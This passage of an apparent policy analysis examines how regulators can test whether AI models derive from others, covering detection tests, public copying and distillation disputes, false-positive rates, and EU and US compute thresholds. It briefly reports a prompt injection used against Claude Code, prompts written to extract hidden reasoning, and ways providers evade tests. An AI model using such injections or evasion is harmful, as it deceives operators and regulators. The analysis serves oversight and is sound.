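A stronger option for a regulator that can demand the weights is to inspect them for signs of derivation, then check that the public service is running the same model. Dilution also works against the second step, which is an equality test. When Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an 8-bit copy into those of 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the maximum mean discrepancy test did no better than chance once the copy supplied 20% of the answers. The regulator can't simply look for identical text either, because they found that commercial services never exactly matched a local copy of the same model across 100 prompts, even with greedy decoding.

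*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for services that use another model for only some requests. The tester sends each prompt once and uses the inspected copy to measure how surprising each answer is. Honest settings, such as a higher temperature, shift the whole batch of answers, so the tester adjusts for a general shift. The tester then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected, and compares this count with what a range of honest settings would produce.

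A difficult case was a service that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B but answered some requests with the previous version, Qwen3.6-27B. With answers of up to 30 tokens, the test detected the substitution this often:

| Share of answers from the older model | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| 10% | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| 25% | 40% | 73% | 96% |

Here the tester is looking for the substituted answers, so a larger share of them makes detection easier. Halving the share again requires about four times as many requests, since 400 requests at 5% did about as well as 100 at 10%. When the substitute was a DeepSeek model, 200 requests were enough to detect a 10% share essentially every time.

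The test wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 7% of the time. Keeping the rate this low required careful calibration, because some providers use settings that discourage a model from repeating itself. When Mei and colleagues left those settings out of the calibration, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service 27% of the time. Another service openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% of trials with long ones. A regulator therefore needs to know a service's settings as well as its weights. The test also had one serious weakness. When the older Qwen model's answers came from its developer's own platform and were up to 400 tokens long, the test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even with a 25% share and 400 requests.

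Special hardware could make this check much harder to evade. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the provider can't secretly alter, and give customers signed evidence of which software and weights are running there. Cai and colleagues measured how much this slowed Llama 3 8B on one chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the service produced 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to start each answer.

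The provider has to agree to use this hardware, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. The signed evidence identifies only the running weights, not their origin, so someone still has to inspect the weights for signs of derivation.

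## How evidence from outputs has fared in public disputes

None of the public disputes below depended on a formal test with controls and a p-value. The closest was the 2024 dispute over a vision model called Llama3-V, in which the accusers had a set of questions that no unrelated model should have been able to answer.

### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

Three developers, two of them Stanford undergraduates, released Llama3-V in late May 2024 as a rival to the leading commercial models that can interpret images. According to ScheerPost's *Stanford University team issues apology over allegations of copying Chinese project* (2024), it reached the top five on Hugging Face's list of trending models.

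A Hugging Face user, pzc163, soon accused Llama3-V's developers of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. In *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, pzc163 compared the models' files rather than their outputs. The two configuration files were the same apart from variable names, and Llama3-V's code looked like a reformatted copy of MiniCPM's. Llama3-V's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, included special tokens that the MiniCPM team had only just defined. The Llama3-V developers said they had taken the tokenizer from an earlier MiniCPM model, but that model's tokenizer file was different.

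Copied code doesn't prove that weights were copied, because a developer can use someone else's code to train a model from random weights. The MiniCPM team then ran a test based on its model's unannounced ability to read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, which carry a rare ancient script from China's Warring States period. The team had labelled the training images itself and had not released them.

The team showed 1,000 images of these characters to several models built on Llama 3, and counted how often each pair gave exactly the same answer. MiniCPM and Llama3-V did so 87% of the time, and every other pair 0% of the time. MiniCPM misread 236 images and Llama3-V misread 194, including 182 that both misread.

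These figures also give a rough count of the identical mistakes. If both models were wrong on 182 images, both were right on 752. The models agreed on about 870 images (87%), so on about 118 they gave the same wrong answer. That is about two-thirds of the images both misread.

The models in the other pairs probably couldn't read the script at all, so their zeros don't show how often two models that can read it would agree. But similar training data, the usual innocent explanation for agreement, hardly applies when nobody outside the MiniCPM team had the data.

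Llama3-V's developers could in principle have trained on MiniCPM's answers instead of copying its weights, but they would have needed pictures of the bamboo characters and a reason to ask about an unadvertised ability. The files also pointed to copied weights. Llama3-V's checkpoint ran correctly on MiniCPM's code once MiniCPM's team had renamed the checkpoint's parameters. When the team added noise to MiniCPM's weights, the resulting model scored almost the same as Llama3-V on the bamboo characters.

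The Llama3-V developers had already hidden their model's Hugging Face page when pzc163 made the accusation there, so the bamboo test can't explain why they hid it. The test may have contributed to the apology that followed. In the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*, the two students admit that "our architecture is very similar" to MiniCPM's. ScheerPost adds that they attributed the code to the third developer and said they had lost contact with that developer. This admission is narrower than the accusation, since two models can share an architecture without sharing weights. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor on the MiniCPM team, relied on more than the tests. Sun (2024) quotes him as saying that "the evidence and their reactions" had more or less confirmed the plagiarism.

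### South Korea's rule on training from scratch

In January 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT had to decide whether the five teams it was supporting to build national AI models had trained them from scratch, as it required. KoreaTechDesk reports that the ministry judged this by technical evidence such as random starting weights and a complete training record, and that a model that reused pretrained weights would not qualify.

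Ko Suk-hyun, the head of Sionic AI, publicly suggested that Upstage, one of the five teams, had fine-tuned its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. He compared the models' weights rather than their outputs, and found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between their LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals passing through each layer.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because these weights are mostly positive and close together in size, so almost any two sets of them have a high cosine similarity. For example, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises where the other falls. Their Pearson correlation, which subtracts each set's average first, is −1.

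Sionic AI later made this correction itself. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* adds a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, called INTELLECT-3, and an unrelated Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-MoE. These are the figures for the layer in which each pair was most similar:

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | Fine-tune and parent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
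| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The original accusation had no control. Comparing GLM with Phi would have shown that 0.99 was an ordinary result for unrelated models. The two disputed models could also be checked against each other, layer by layer. If Solar derived from GLM, each layer of Solar should resemble the same layer of GLM more than it resembles GLM's other layers. But the average cosine similarity was 0.95 for matching layers and 0.94 for the rest.

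Sionic AI also warns that LayerNorm weights are too small a part of a model to prove or rule out derivation. A derivative trained much further than INTELLECT-3 might correlate less with its parent.

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, replied at a public session on 2 January by presenting training logs, checkpoints and loss curves. They showed a model that began with a high error and improved over three months, as a model with random starting weights should. A loss curve alone is weak evidence because it could come from another training run. Checkpoints are stronger evidence because an inspector can check whether each one plausibly follows from the one before and whether the last matches the released model.

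KoreaTechDesk reports Upstage's figure that only 0.0004% of Solar's parameters matched GLM's, and says the rest were unique. Solar has 47 layers, each with two sets of 4,096 LayerNorm weights, which makes about 385,000 weights in total, or 0.0004% of 100 billion. The figure therefore probably describes the share of the model that the accusation covered, and doesn't show that anyone compared the other 99.9996%.

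The ministry put Upstage through another round of verification. On 15 January it let Upstage, LG AI Research and SK Telecom continue, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Upstage also survived the next cut, in August (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry evidently accepted that Solar met its rule, but it did not disclose the teams' scores on each item, according to Bizhankook.

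The ministry reached the opposite conclusion about Naver Cloud. Critics had noticed that its model's vision encoder, which turns images into numbers the language model can use, resembled the one in Alibaba's Qwen. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) cites an analysis that put the cosine similarity at 99.51%. Naver acknowledged using Qwen's encoder. Naver passed the performance tests, but the ministry eliminated it for reusing the encoder's weights, and Naver said it respected the decision (Digital Today, *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project*). Vice minister Ryu Je-myung compared using existing weights to "free-riding" on someone else's learning.

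The cosine similarity of 96.8% was misleading, although it was nearly as high as the 99.51% that pointed to real copying. After Naver's admission, nobody needed to work out what the 99.51% meant. A text-only behavioural test would probably have missed the Naver case, because the copied part was a vision encoder, which runs only when someone sends the model an image.

### Accusations of distillation against Chinese developers

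The largest disputes of 2026 concern distillation, so copied weights are not at issue. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September and covered seven Chinese companies. The reports give these counts of exchanges:

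| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days |

SenseTime, the seventh company, has no count.

Anthropic's evidence is about who used Claude and how. In February it said it had linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, details attached to each request, and the infrastructure behind them, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The February report uses "behavioral fingerprinting"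 to mean spotting suspicious patterns in customers' requests. It doesn't describe any comparison of Claude's outputs with those of the accused companies' models.

Logs of this kind can show that someone collected Claude's answers in bulk. Identifying the company responsible can be difficult because many customers share the same proxy services. Some of the accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Showing that the company then trained a model on the answers requires further evidence. Anthropic says that Alibaba's transcripts went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It may sometimes be able to see the training directly, since it reports that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs.

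Outsiders can't check any of this without the logs. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it argued in its February report that distillation strengthens the case for those restrictions. This interest in the outcome is a good reason for someone else to examine the logs, though it doesn't mean they are wrong.

The US government has made similar accusations. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop its Kimi K3 model. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that he also claimed Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between ways of reaching American models. A few days before Kratsios's statement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government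 could sanction Chinese developers if proof of copying emerged.

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory, AA26-251A, against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). The fullest summary, SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes evidence much like Anthropic's: groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, resellers that hide where requests come from, and prompts written to get a model to write out its hidden reasoning. It also lists which American models each company targeted and what the company wanted from them.

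The advisory repeats the most prominent accusation, that Moonshot used Fable for Kimi K3, but this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's September report. The report says that Moonshot relayed customer requests mostly to Opus, a less capable class of Claude model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is one that Zhipu gave up. The government may have information from resellers or other companies, but Anthropic's published account doesn't confirm the accusation.

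SecureWorld says that DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of its V3 and R1 models, and lists Claude 3.7 and several later Claude models among the targets. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those Claude models came out, so those Claude models can only have helped train later versions of V3 and R1.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang rejected the accusations and called them a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. Further accusations followed in October about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reports that these were based largely on anonymous sources and statements from American providers,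 and that no public technical evidence has verified them.

Tests of outputs could supply some of the missing evidence, because they check for an effect on the finished model. The watermark test described earlier would be the most convincing, but it can't settle the July accusation, because Kimi K3 came out that month and Anthropic has watermarked only Claude models released since August 2026. A positive result on another model also wouldn't show that its developer had queried Claude, since the developer could have obtained Claude's outputs from someone else. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from other people's conversations with Claude.

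### Models that give another model's name

Users sometimes accuse a developer of copying because its model has identified itself as Claude or ChatGPT, which is easy to notice and screenshot. This is weak evidence because a model has no record of its origins to look up. When asked its name, it produces whatever answer its training and prompt make likely.

A model may identify itself as another model because it was distilled from that model, because it was trained on web pages, which contain many conversations with well-known chatbots, or because a system message gave it the other name. SecureWorld reports that MiniMax used a prompt injection (text written to override a model's instructions) to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

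A chatbot offered under another name may sometimes be correct when it says it is Claude. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek did something similar with selected requests from people using its models through certain coding tools. If one of these customers got the reply "I am Claude", it would be evidence of a misleading service, but not of how Moonshot or DeepSeek trained its own models.

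Forwarding also affects more careful tests. Someone who ran an agreement test on DeepSeek through one of those coding tools might unknowingly compare Claude with itself and find a near-perfect match. To avoid this, a tester can run the model from downloaded weights if the developer has released them. Otherwise, the tester can reach the service by several routes and check that the results agree.

The likelihood ratio used earlier for shared mistakes can also measure how strongly self-naming suggests distillation. Suppose that 30% of models distilled from Claude sometimes call themselves Claude, and that 10% of other recent models do too. The ratio is then 3, no higher than when two models both give Sydney as the capital of Australia. If a model never calls itself Claude, the ratio is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.8, which is very weak evidence against distillation. The name is also one of the easiest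 things for a developer hiding distillation to filter out of the training data.

### What turned suspicion into a finding

| Dispute | First grounds for suspicion | What moved it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-V | Matching code and configuration files | Shared mistakes on private data, a checkpoint that ran on MiniCPM's code, and an apology |
| Upstage | Similar LayerNorm weights, with no control | Training records, a comparison with controls, and the ministry's decision to let Upstage continue |
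| Naver Cloud | Similar vision encoders | Naver's admission and the ministry's ruling |
| Chinese developers and distillation | Account activity | Findings by Anthropic and US agencies, based mainly on records that outsiders can't inspect |

In the first three disputes, the accused developers either admitted something or opened their records. The evidence from outputs was strongest in the Llama3-V case, but it came after the file comparisons and alongside evidence from the checkpoint, so it's hard to know whether the outputs alone would have been enough. In the two Korean cases, the ministry could rule because it had defined training from scratch and could eliminate a team that didn't meet the definition.

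The distillation disputes have no equivalent so far. An independent inspector with access to both sides' records could test the accusation against Moonshot quite directly by searching Kimi K3's training data for answers in Anthropic's logs. Exact matches would be very strong evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers. Finding none would mean less, because Anthropic says these companies clean and rewrite transcripts before training on them, and the inspector would have to trust that Moonshot had handed over all its data.

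## When a result is strong enough for a compliance decision

South Korea's ministry could demand records from the teams it was funding, but a regulator who tests models from outside may have only a positive result. What that result justifies depends on the test's error rates, how common derivation is among the pairs tested, and the legal consequences of derivation.

### What a positive result means

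Zhang and colleagues report that Stemma, their test for inherited mistakes, finds 87.8% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. If a regulator tests 1,000 pairs, of which 100 are related, Stemma flags about 88 of the related pairs and 9 of the 900 unrelated ones, so 91% of the flagged pairs are related. If only 10 of the 1,000 are related, it flags about 9 of those and 10 unrelated pairs, so only 47% of the flagged pairs are related.

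A positive result multiplies the odds of derivation by the likelihood ratio, 0.878/0.01, or about 88. The table shows the effect on different priors. Its last column uses a false positive rate of 1.8%, which Stemma's benchmark can't rule out, as explained below.

| Share of tested pairs that are related | Chance that a flagged pair is related, at a 1% false positive rate | The same, at 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
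| 1 in 2 | 99% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 5% |

These figures are averages over all flagged pairs. A suspect that matches the parent on 158 of Stemma's 160 answers is much more likely to be related than one that barely reaches the cut-off.

Nobody knows what share of model pairs are related, so the regulator has to estimate it from how each case came to its attention. If it compares every new model with every well-known one, very few pairs will be related. If an employee has reported that a developer reused another company's weights, the pair is much more likely to be related, even before any test. To count as separate evidence, the initial suspicion must rest on something the test doesn't measure. If a rival complains that two models make the same odd mistakes, and Stemma then finds those mistakes, the regulator still has only one piece of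 evidence.

A low base rate can make most of a test's alarms false. FLIPS identifies a model's exact configuration, and Richardeau and colleagues also used it to detect configurations that a regulator had never assessed. When 10% of configurations were new, FLIPS detected 41% of them, but only 23% of its alarms were correct. At those rates, checking 1,000 services would find 41 of the 100 new configurations and raise about 137 false alarms. If only 1% were new and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 3% of the alarms would be correct.

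The same experiment shows that a cut-off may not carry over to new cases. Richardeau and colleagues set theirs to catch half of the simulated new configurations, but it caught a smaller share of the real ones. Ertan and colleagues warn that in membership inference, too, a cut-off chosen on one kind of text may not control false positives on another. A regulator therefore can't assume that Stemma's 1% applies to a model family outside its benchmark.

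### How low a false positive rate the evidence can support

Stemma's benchmark has 672 unrelated pairs. Suppose that a stricter cut-off produced no false alarms among them. The true false positive rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the pairs were independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be

(1 − *p*)⁶⁷².

If the false-alarm rate *p* were about 0.45%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in the test would be 5%. A tester who saw none could therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.45%, but could not claim a much lower limit. When there are no false alarms, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of unrelated pairs tested. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 unrelated pairs with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000.

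At the published 1% cut-off, Stemma can raise at most six false alarms in 672 pairs, because seven would be more than 1%. Six false alarms in 672 independent pairs give an upper limit of about 1.8% on the false-alarm rate, as shown in the last column of the table above.

Both limits are too optimistic because the 672 pairs share models. Zhang and colleagues used only 56 models, in seven groups of eight, with each group built around one pretrained model. They made the pairs by comparing each of 14 source models with the 48 models outside its group. If a Llama model shares few mistakes with Mistral, it will probably share few with Mistral's fine-tunes too, so eight comparisons may provide little more information than one.

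The table shows how much this could matter if there were no false alarms:

| What counts as one independent observation | Number | Upper limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair of models | 672 | 0.45% |
| Each pair of groups, counting both directions | 42 | 6.9% |
| Each pair of groups, counted once | 21 | 13% |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic, because a model and its fine-tunes don't behave identically. The right limit lies between the extremes. A tester can get a more realistic estimate by leaving out one group at a time, choosing the cut-off from the other groups, and counting false alarms in the group left out.

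Adding more fine-tunes from Hugging Face would increase the number of pairs without adding much independent evidence. To lower the limit, the tester needs more models that developers trained separately from random weights, and those are much scarcer.

### Where EU duties depend on lineage

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on how to add up training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

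The provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in this class despite its compute, but must supply the evidence. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

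The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the compute. They don't bind providers, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

| How the developer made the model | Compute that counts towards 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| It trained its own earlier model further | The earlier training and the new training |
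| It started from another company's weights | The training behind those weights and the new training |
| It merged several models | The training behind all the merged weights |
| It distilled another model | The new training, plus the work of generating the teacher's answers unless they are publicly accessible; not the teacher's own training |

Confusing copied weights with distillation could therefore lead to a serious error in counting a model's training compute. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model that resembles another company's, which took 2 × 10²⁵. If the developer started from the other model's weights, the total is 2.4 × 10²⁵. If it only trained on the other model's answers, the total is 4 × 10²⁴ plus the compute used to generate them. A regulator can't determine whether the model is above the threshold from a behavioural test that doesn't distinguish these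 two cases.

It also matters which company did the further training, and a model's outputs can't show that. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original model took 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations and further training takes 1 × 10²⁴. If the original developer does the further training, its model crosses the threshold, but if an unconnected company does it, the Commission would not normally treat that company as a provider, even though the total is the same.

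When the modifying company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines use a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original is a systemic-risk model, and about 3.3 × 10²² otherwise. A company that exceeds the one-third limit usually takes on only limited duties, mainly documenting the modification and its data. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

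Lineage can also affect whether a developer is exempt from documentation requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of genuinely open-source models may not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, unless the model counts as a systemic risk. A developer could release two open models, declare that each used less than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and keep no documentation for either. If one model started from the other and their combined compute exceeded the threshold, the exemption would no longer apply to the later model. Open models are also among the easiest to test, because anyone can download them.

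A developer might sometimes want to prove that a new model is an update of an old one, because this could give it a later compliance deadline. Providers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with these rules, and the guidelines extend this to the model's whole lifecycle, including the same provider's later development of it. But the developer could train the new model to imitate the old one, so a strong behavioural match would be poor evidence that the new model is an update.

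### California and New York

As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by giving each stage of training a different name. But the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself used or intends to use, so a small company doesn't become one merely by fine-tuning a very large model.

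The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 treated distillation differently from the EU's guidelines. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. Evidence of distillation could therefore have brought a model under the law even if its training compute was far below 10²⁶ operations. Lawmakers later revised the Act to bring it closer to California's law, so a regulator should check the definition that applies from 1 January 2027 before relying on the distillation clause.

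### Why derivation does not fix the sum

Suppose a developer declares two training jobs to the EU. Job A used 6 × 10²⁴ operations and job B used 5 × 10²⁴, so each is below the threshold. A behavioural test then shows convincingly that model B derives from job A. The compute behind model B still depends on which of job A's checkpoints it started from:

| Where job B started | Compute behind model B | Above 10²⁵? |
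|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Job A's halfway checkpoint | 3 × 10²⁴ + 5 × 10²⁴ = 8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Job A's final checkpoint | 6 × 10²⁴ + 5 × 10²⁴ = 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

If job B started after a fraction *f* of job A's compute, the total is (6*f* + 5) × 10²⁴, which exceeds 10²⁵ only if *f* is more than 5/6, or about 83%. The test rejects the first row of the table but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

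This count follows the annex to the guidelines, which includes compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If job B branched from job A at the halfway point, the second half of job A contributed nothing to model B. A regulator could argue for a stricter reading, because the guidelines elsewhere treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. If both branches count as one model, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ wherever job B started.

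The guidelines give no example of a branch. The annex seems the better guide, because in the halfway scenario no set of weights was trained with more than 8 × 10²⁴ operations.

Merged models can lead a regulator to count the same training twice. Suppose a developer takes a base model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, makes two fine-tunes with 5 × 10²³ each, and averages their weights. Adding the two fine-tunes' totals gives 1.7 × 10²⁵, which counts the base twice. Counting it once gives 9 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. A regulator who knows that the merged model has two parents also needs to know whether those parents share an ancestor.

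Even knowing which model the developer started from may not settle a close case, because the guidelines accept compute estimates with an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. A reported total of 8 × 10²⁴ could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵, and a reported 1.1 × 10²⁵ could be as low as 7.7 × 10²⁴. To narrow the range, the regulator needs figures that no test of outputs can supply, such as the number of chips, how long they ran and how fully the developer used them.

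### Whether training order could date the branch

The training-order test might help to find the branch point. A model that branched from job A halfway through can't have been affected by the order of the text that job A used afterwards. This use is inferred from how the test works, and it would need to be tried on models with known branch points before a regulator relied on it.

In the example, the tester would take documents only from the last sixth of job A and check whether model B's predictions follow their training order. If job B had started from an earlier checkpoint, that order could not have affected it through the weights, and shuffling the documents would give a valid p-value. A tiny p-value would therefore suggest that job B started in the last sixth, which would put the total above 10²⁵.

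Such a narrow test needs much more data. Suppose the trace grows steadily through training and gives a correlation of 0.02 over all of job A. About 24,000 documents would then be enough for a p-value of 0.001. Over the last sixth alone, the correlation would be about a sixth as large, so the tester would need 36 times as many documents, or about 860,000. The real number could be higher or lower, because the strength of the trace also depends on the learning rate and how much the model trained afterwards.

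A large p-value would not show that job B branched from job A early, because the trace might be too faint to detect. The tester would first have to show that the test detects the trace in models the developer is known to have branched late. If model B never trained on the documents from the end of job A, it should predict them slightly worse than equally difficult documents from earlier in that job. This difference could be another clue, but it disappears if job B used the same documents, which is quite likely when one developer ran both jobs.

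Two situations could produce a misleadingly late date. The developer may have used the same data order in both jobs, as Pythia's developers did for models of different sizes. Or model B may have learned from the finished model A's outputs, which could carry a trace of the full training order even if no weights were copied. The EU would not count job A's training compute in either situation.

A regulator who can demand job A's training data and the order in which it was used can also demand the checkpoint from which job B started and compare it with the checkpoints saved during job A. That comparison would show much more directly when job B branched from job A. The training-order test is most useful if the developer no longer has the starting checkpoint, or if the regulator doubts that the one supplied is genuine.

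### Comparing two models from the same developer

Questions about separately declared jobs usually concern two models from the same developer, which are especially hard to tell apart. Developers tend to reuse their training data, tokenizer and methods for turning a pretrained model into a chatbot. Two separately trained models can therefore share behaviours that would be strong evidence of derivation if the models came from different companies.

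An average false positive rate can hide a higher rate among models from the same developer. Three of the seven groups in Stemma's benchmark are Qwen models, which Zhang and colleagues included as difficult cases, so 96 of the 672 unrelated pairs compare models from different Qwen groups. If all six possible false alarms fell among those 96 pairs, the false positive rate would be 6.25% for Qwen pairs and zero for the others. If one pair in ten were related, a flagged Qwen pair would then be related 61% of the time instead of 91%. This is a worst case rather than a measured result, but it shows why a regulator should ask for the rate among models from the same developer.

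The developer is also the best source of controls. It could supply:

- models trained from separate random weights on much the same data, to show how much resemblance the shared data produces
- models that it deliberately branched from job A at recorded points, to show what real derivation looks like after different amounts of further training
- several training runs that ended early or failed, as long as the resulting models work well enough to compare.

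The guidelines mention that smaller experimental runs may come before a large pretraining run, so some developers will already have suitable small models. These are better compared with each other than used as controls for a large suspect, because less accurate models make different mistakes. If two small models trained from separate starts agree almost as often as a small model and one derived from it, the test probably can't show whether the large models are related either.

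As with the agreement test, a handful of controls isn't enough to show that a false match is unlikely. Very few developers will have enough large models trained from separate starts, and training them just for the test could cost far more than the original job.

The regulator should also ask for each control's starting weights and training logs, in case the developer has raised the baseline by including a control that secretly descends from job A. If it can get those, it can usually get the suspect's too, and comparing weights would then be more informative than comparing outputs. Developer-supplied controls are mainly useful for deciding whether to request weights and logs.

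### How sure a regulator needs to be

The probability of derivation that justifies an action depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the suspect really is a derivative and *C* the harm of acting when it isn't. Acting does more good than harm, on average, if the probability of derivation is above

*C* / (*B* + *C*).

If acting wrongly does a quarter as much harm as acting rightly does good, the regulator should act above 20%. If it does 19 times as much harm, the regulator should wait for 95%. The table shows how common related pairs would have to be for a positive Stemma result to reach different levels by itself:

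| Probability of derivation required | Related pairs needed, at a 1% false positive rate | The same, at 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 18% | 28% |
| 99% | 53% | 67% |

One positive result can easily justify a closer look, but it raises the probability of derivation to 99% only if the regulator already thought derivation more likely than not. Establishing a breach of a compute rule usually requires facts beyond derivation.

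### Screening

Behavioural tests work well for choosing which models to examine. On Zhang and colleagues' hardware, preparing Stemma's questions for one parent took about 4.5 minutes and testing a suspect took 38 seconds. If one pair in a hundred is related, screening 1,000 pairs leaves about 19 for closer examination and misses only about one of the ten related pairs. About half of the 19 will be false alarms, but at this stage they only take up the regulator's time.

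The main argument against screening is that officials may treat an unflagged model as cleared. Developers who prepare for the test can evade it, so screening may mostly catch the careless ones. The regulator can reduce this risk by examining a random sample of unflagged models. That would give it an estimate of how many derivatives the test misses, which a benchmark of ordinary public models can't provide.

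### Demanding records or weights

A positive result is a good reason to ask for better evidence. EU law follows roughly this order. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request information and that incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. If that information is insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself to check compliance, under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which is a separate ground.

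The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows these evaluations to go well beyond sending prompts, with access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it. This can include all the access that the provider's own employees have, and more. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluation, which would help keep private probes secret for a later test.

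The argument for a low standard of proof when requesting records is that they can clear an innocent developer as well as expose a dishonest one. A 47% chance of derivation seems enough to justify a narrow request, such as one for the starting checkpoint and compute log of a single job. Most providers already have to keep documentation of their training, so a regulator may not need a test to ask for it. The test then mainly helps the regulator decide which records to check carefully.

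Even a confidential request for a developer's records takes staff time and puts trade secrets at some risk. A competitor could also run many tests and report only the most suspicious result to trigger an investigation, so the regulator should repeat the test on new probes before acting on such a complaint. It should require stronger evidence to demand weights than to demand records, such as a match that stands out against other models from the same developer.

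### Corroboration

Regulators can use a behavioural test to check a developer's records, because forging a training log is easier than making a released model's behaviour match it. If the records say that job B started from random weights but several tests link it closely to job A, the regulator has good reason to look for missing files. A positive result can also support a witness's account or a comparison of weights.

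A second positive result is weaker evidence if both tests tend to wrongly flag the same pairs. Suppose a second test has the same error rates as Stemma. If its errors are independent of Stemma's, two positive results raise the probability of derivation from 1% to nearly 99%. If it also flags half of the unrelated pairs that Stemma wrongly flags, they raise it only to about 61%. Such overlap can occur because similar training data can cause false positives in both the agreement test and a test of shared mistakes.

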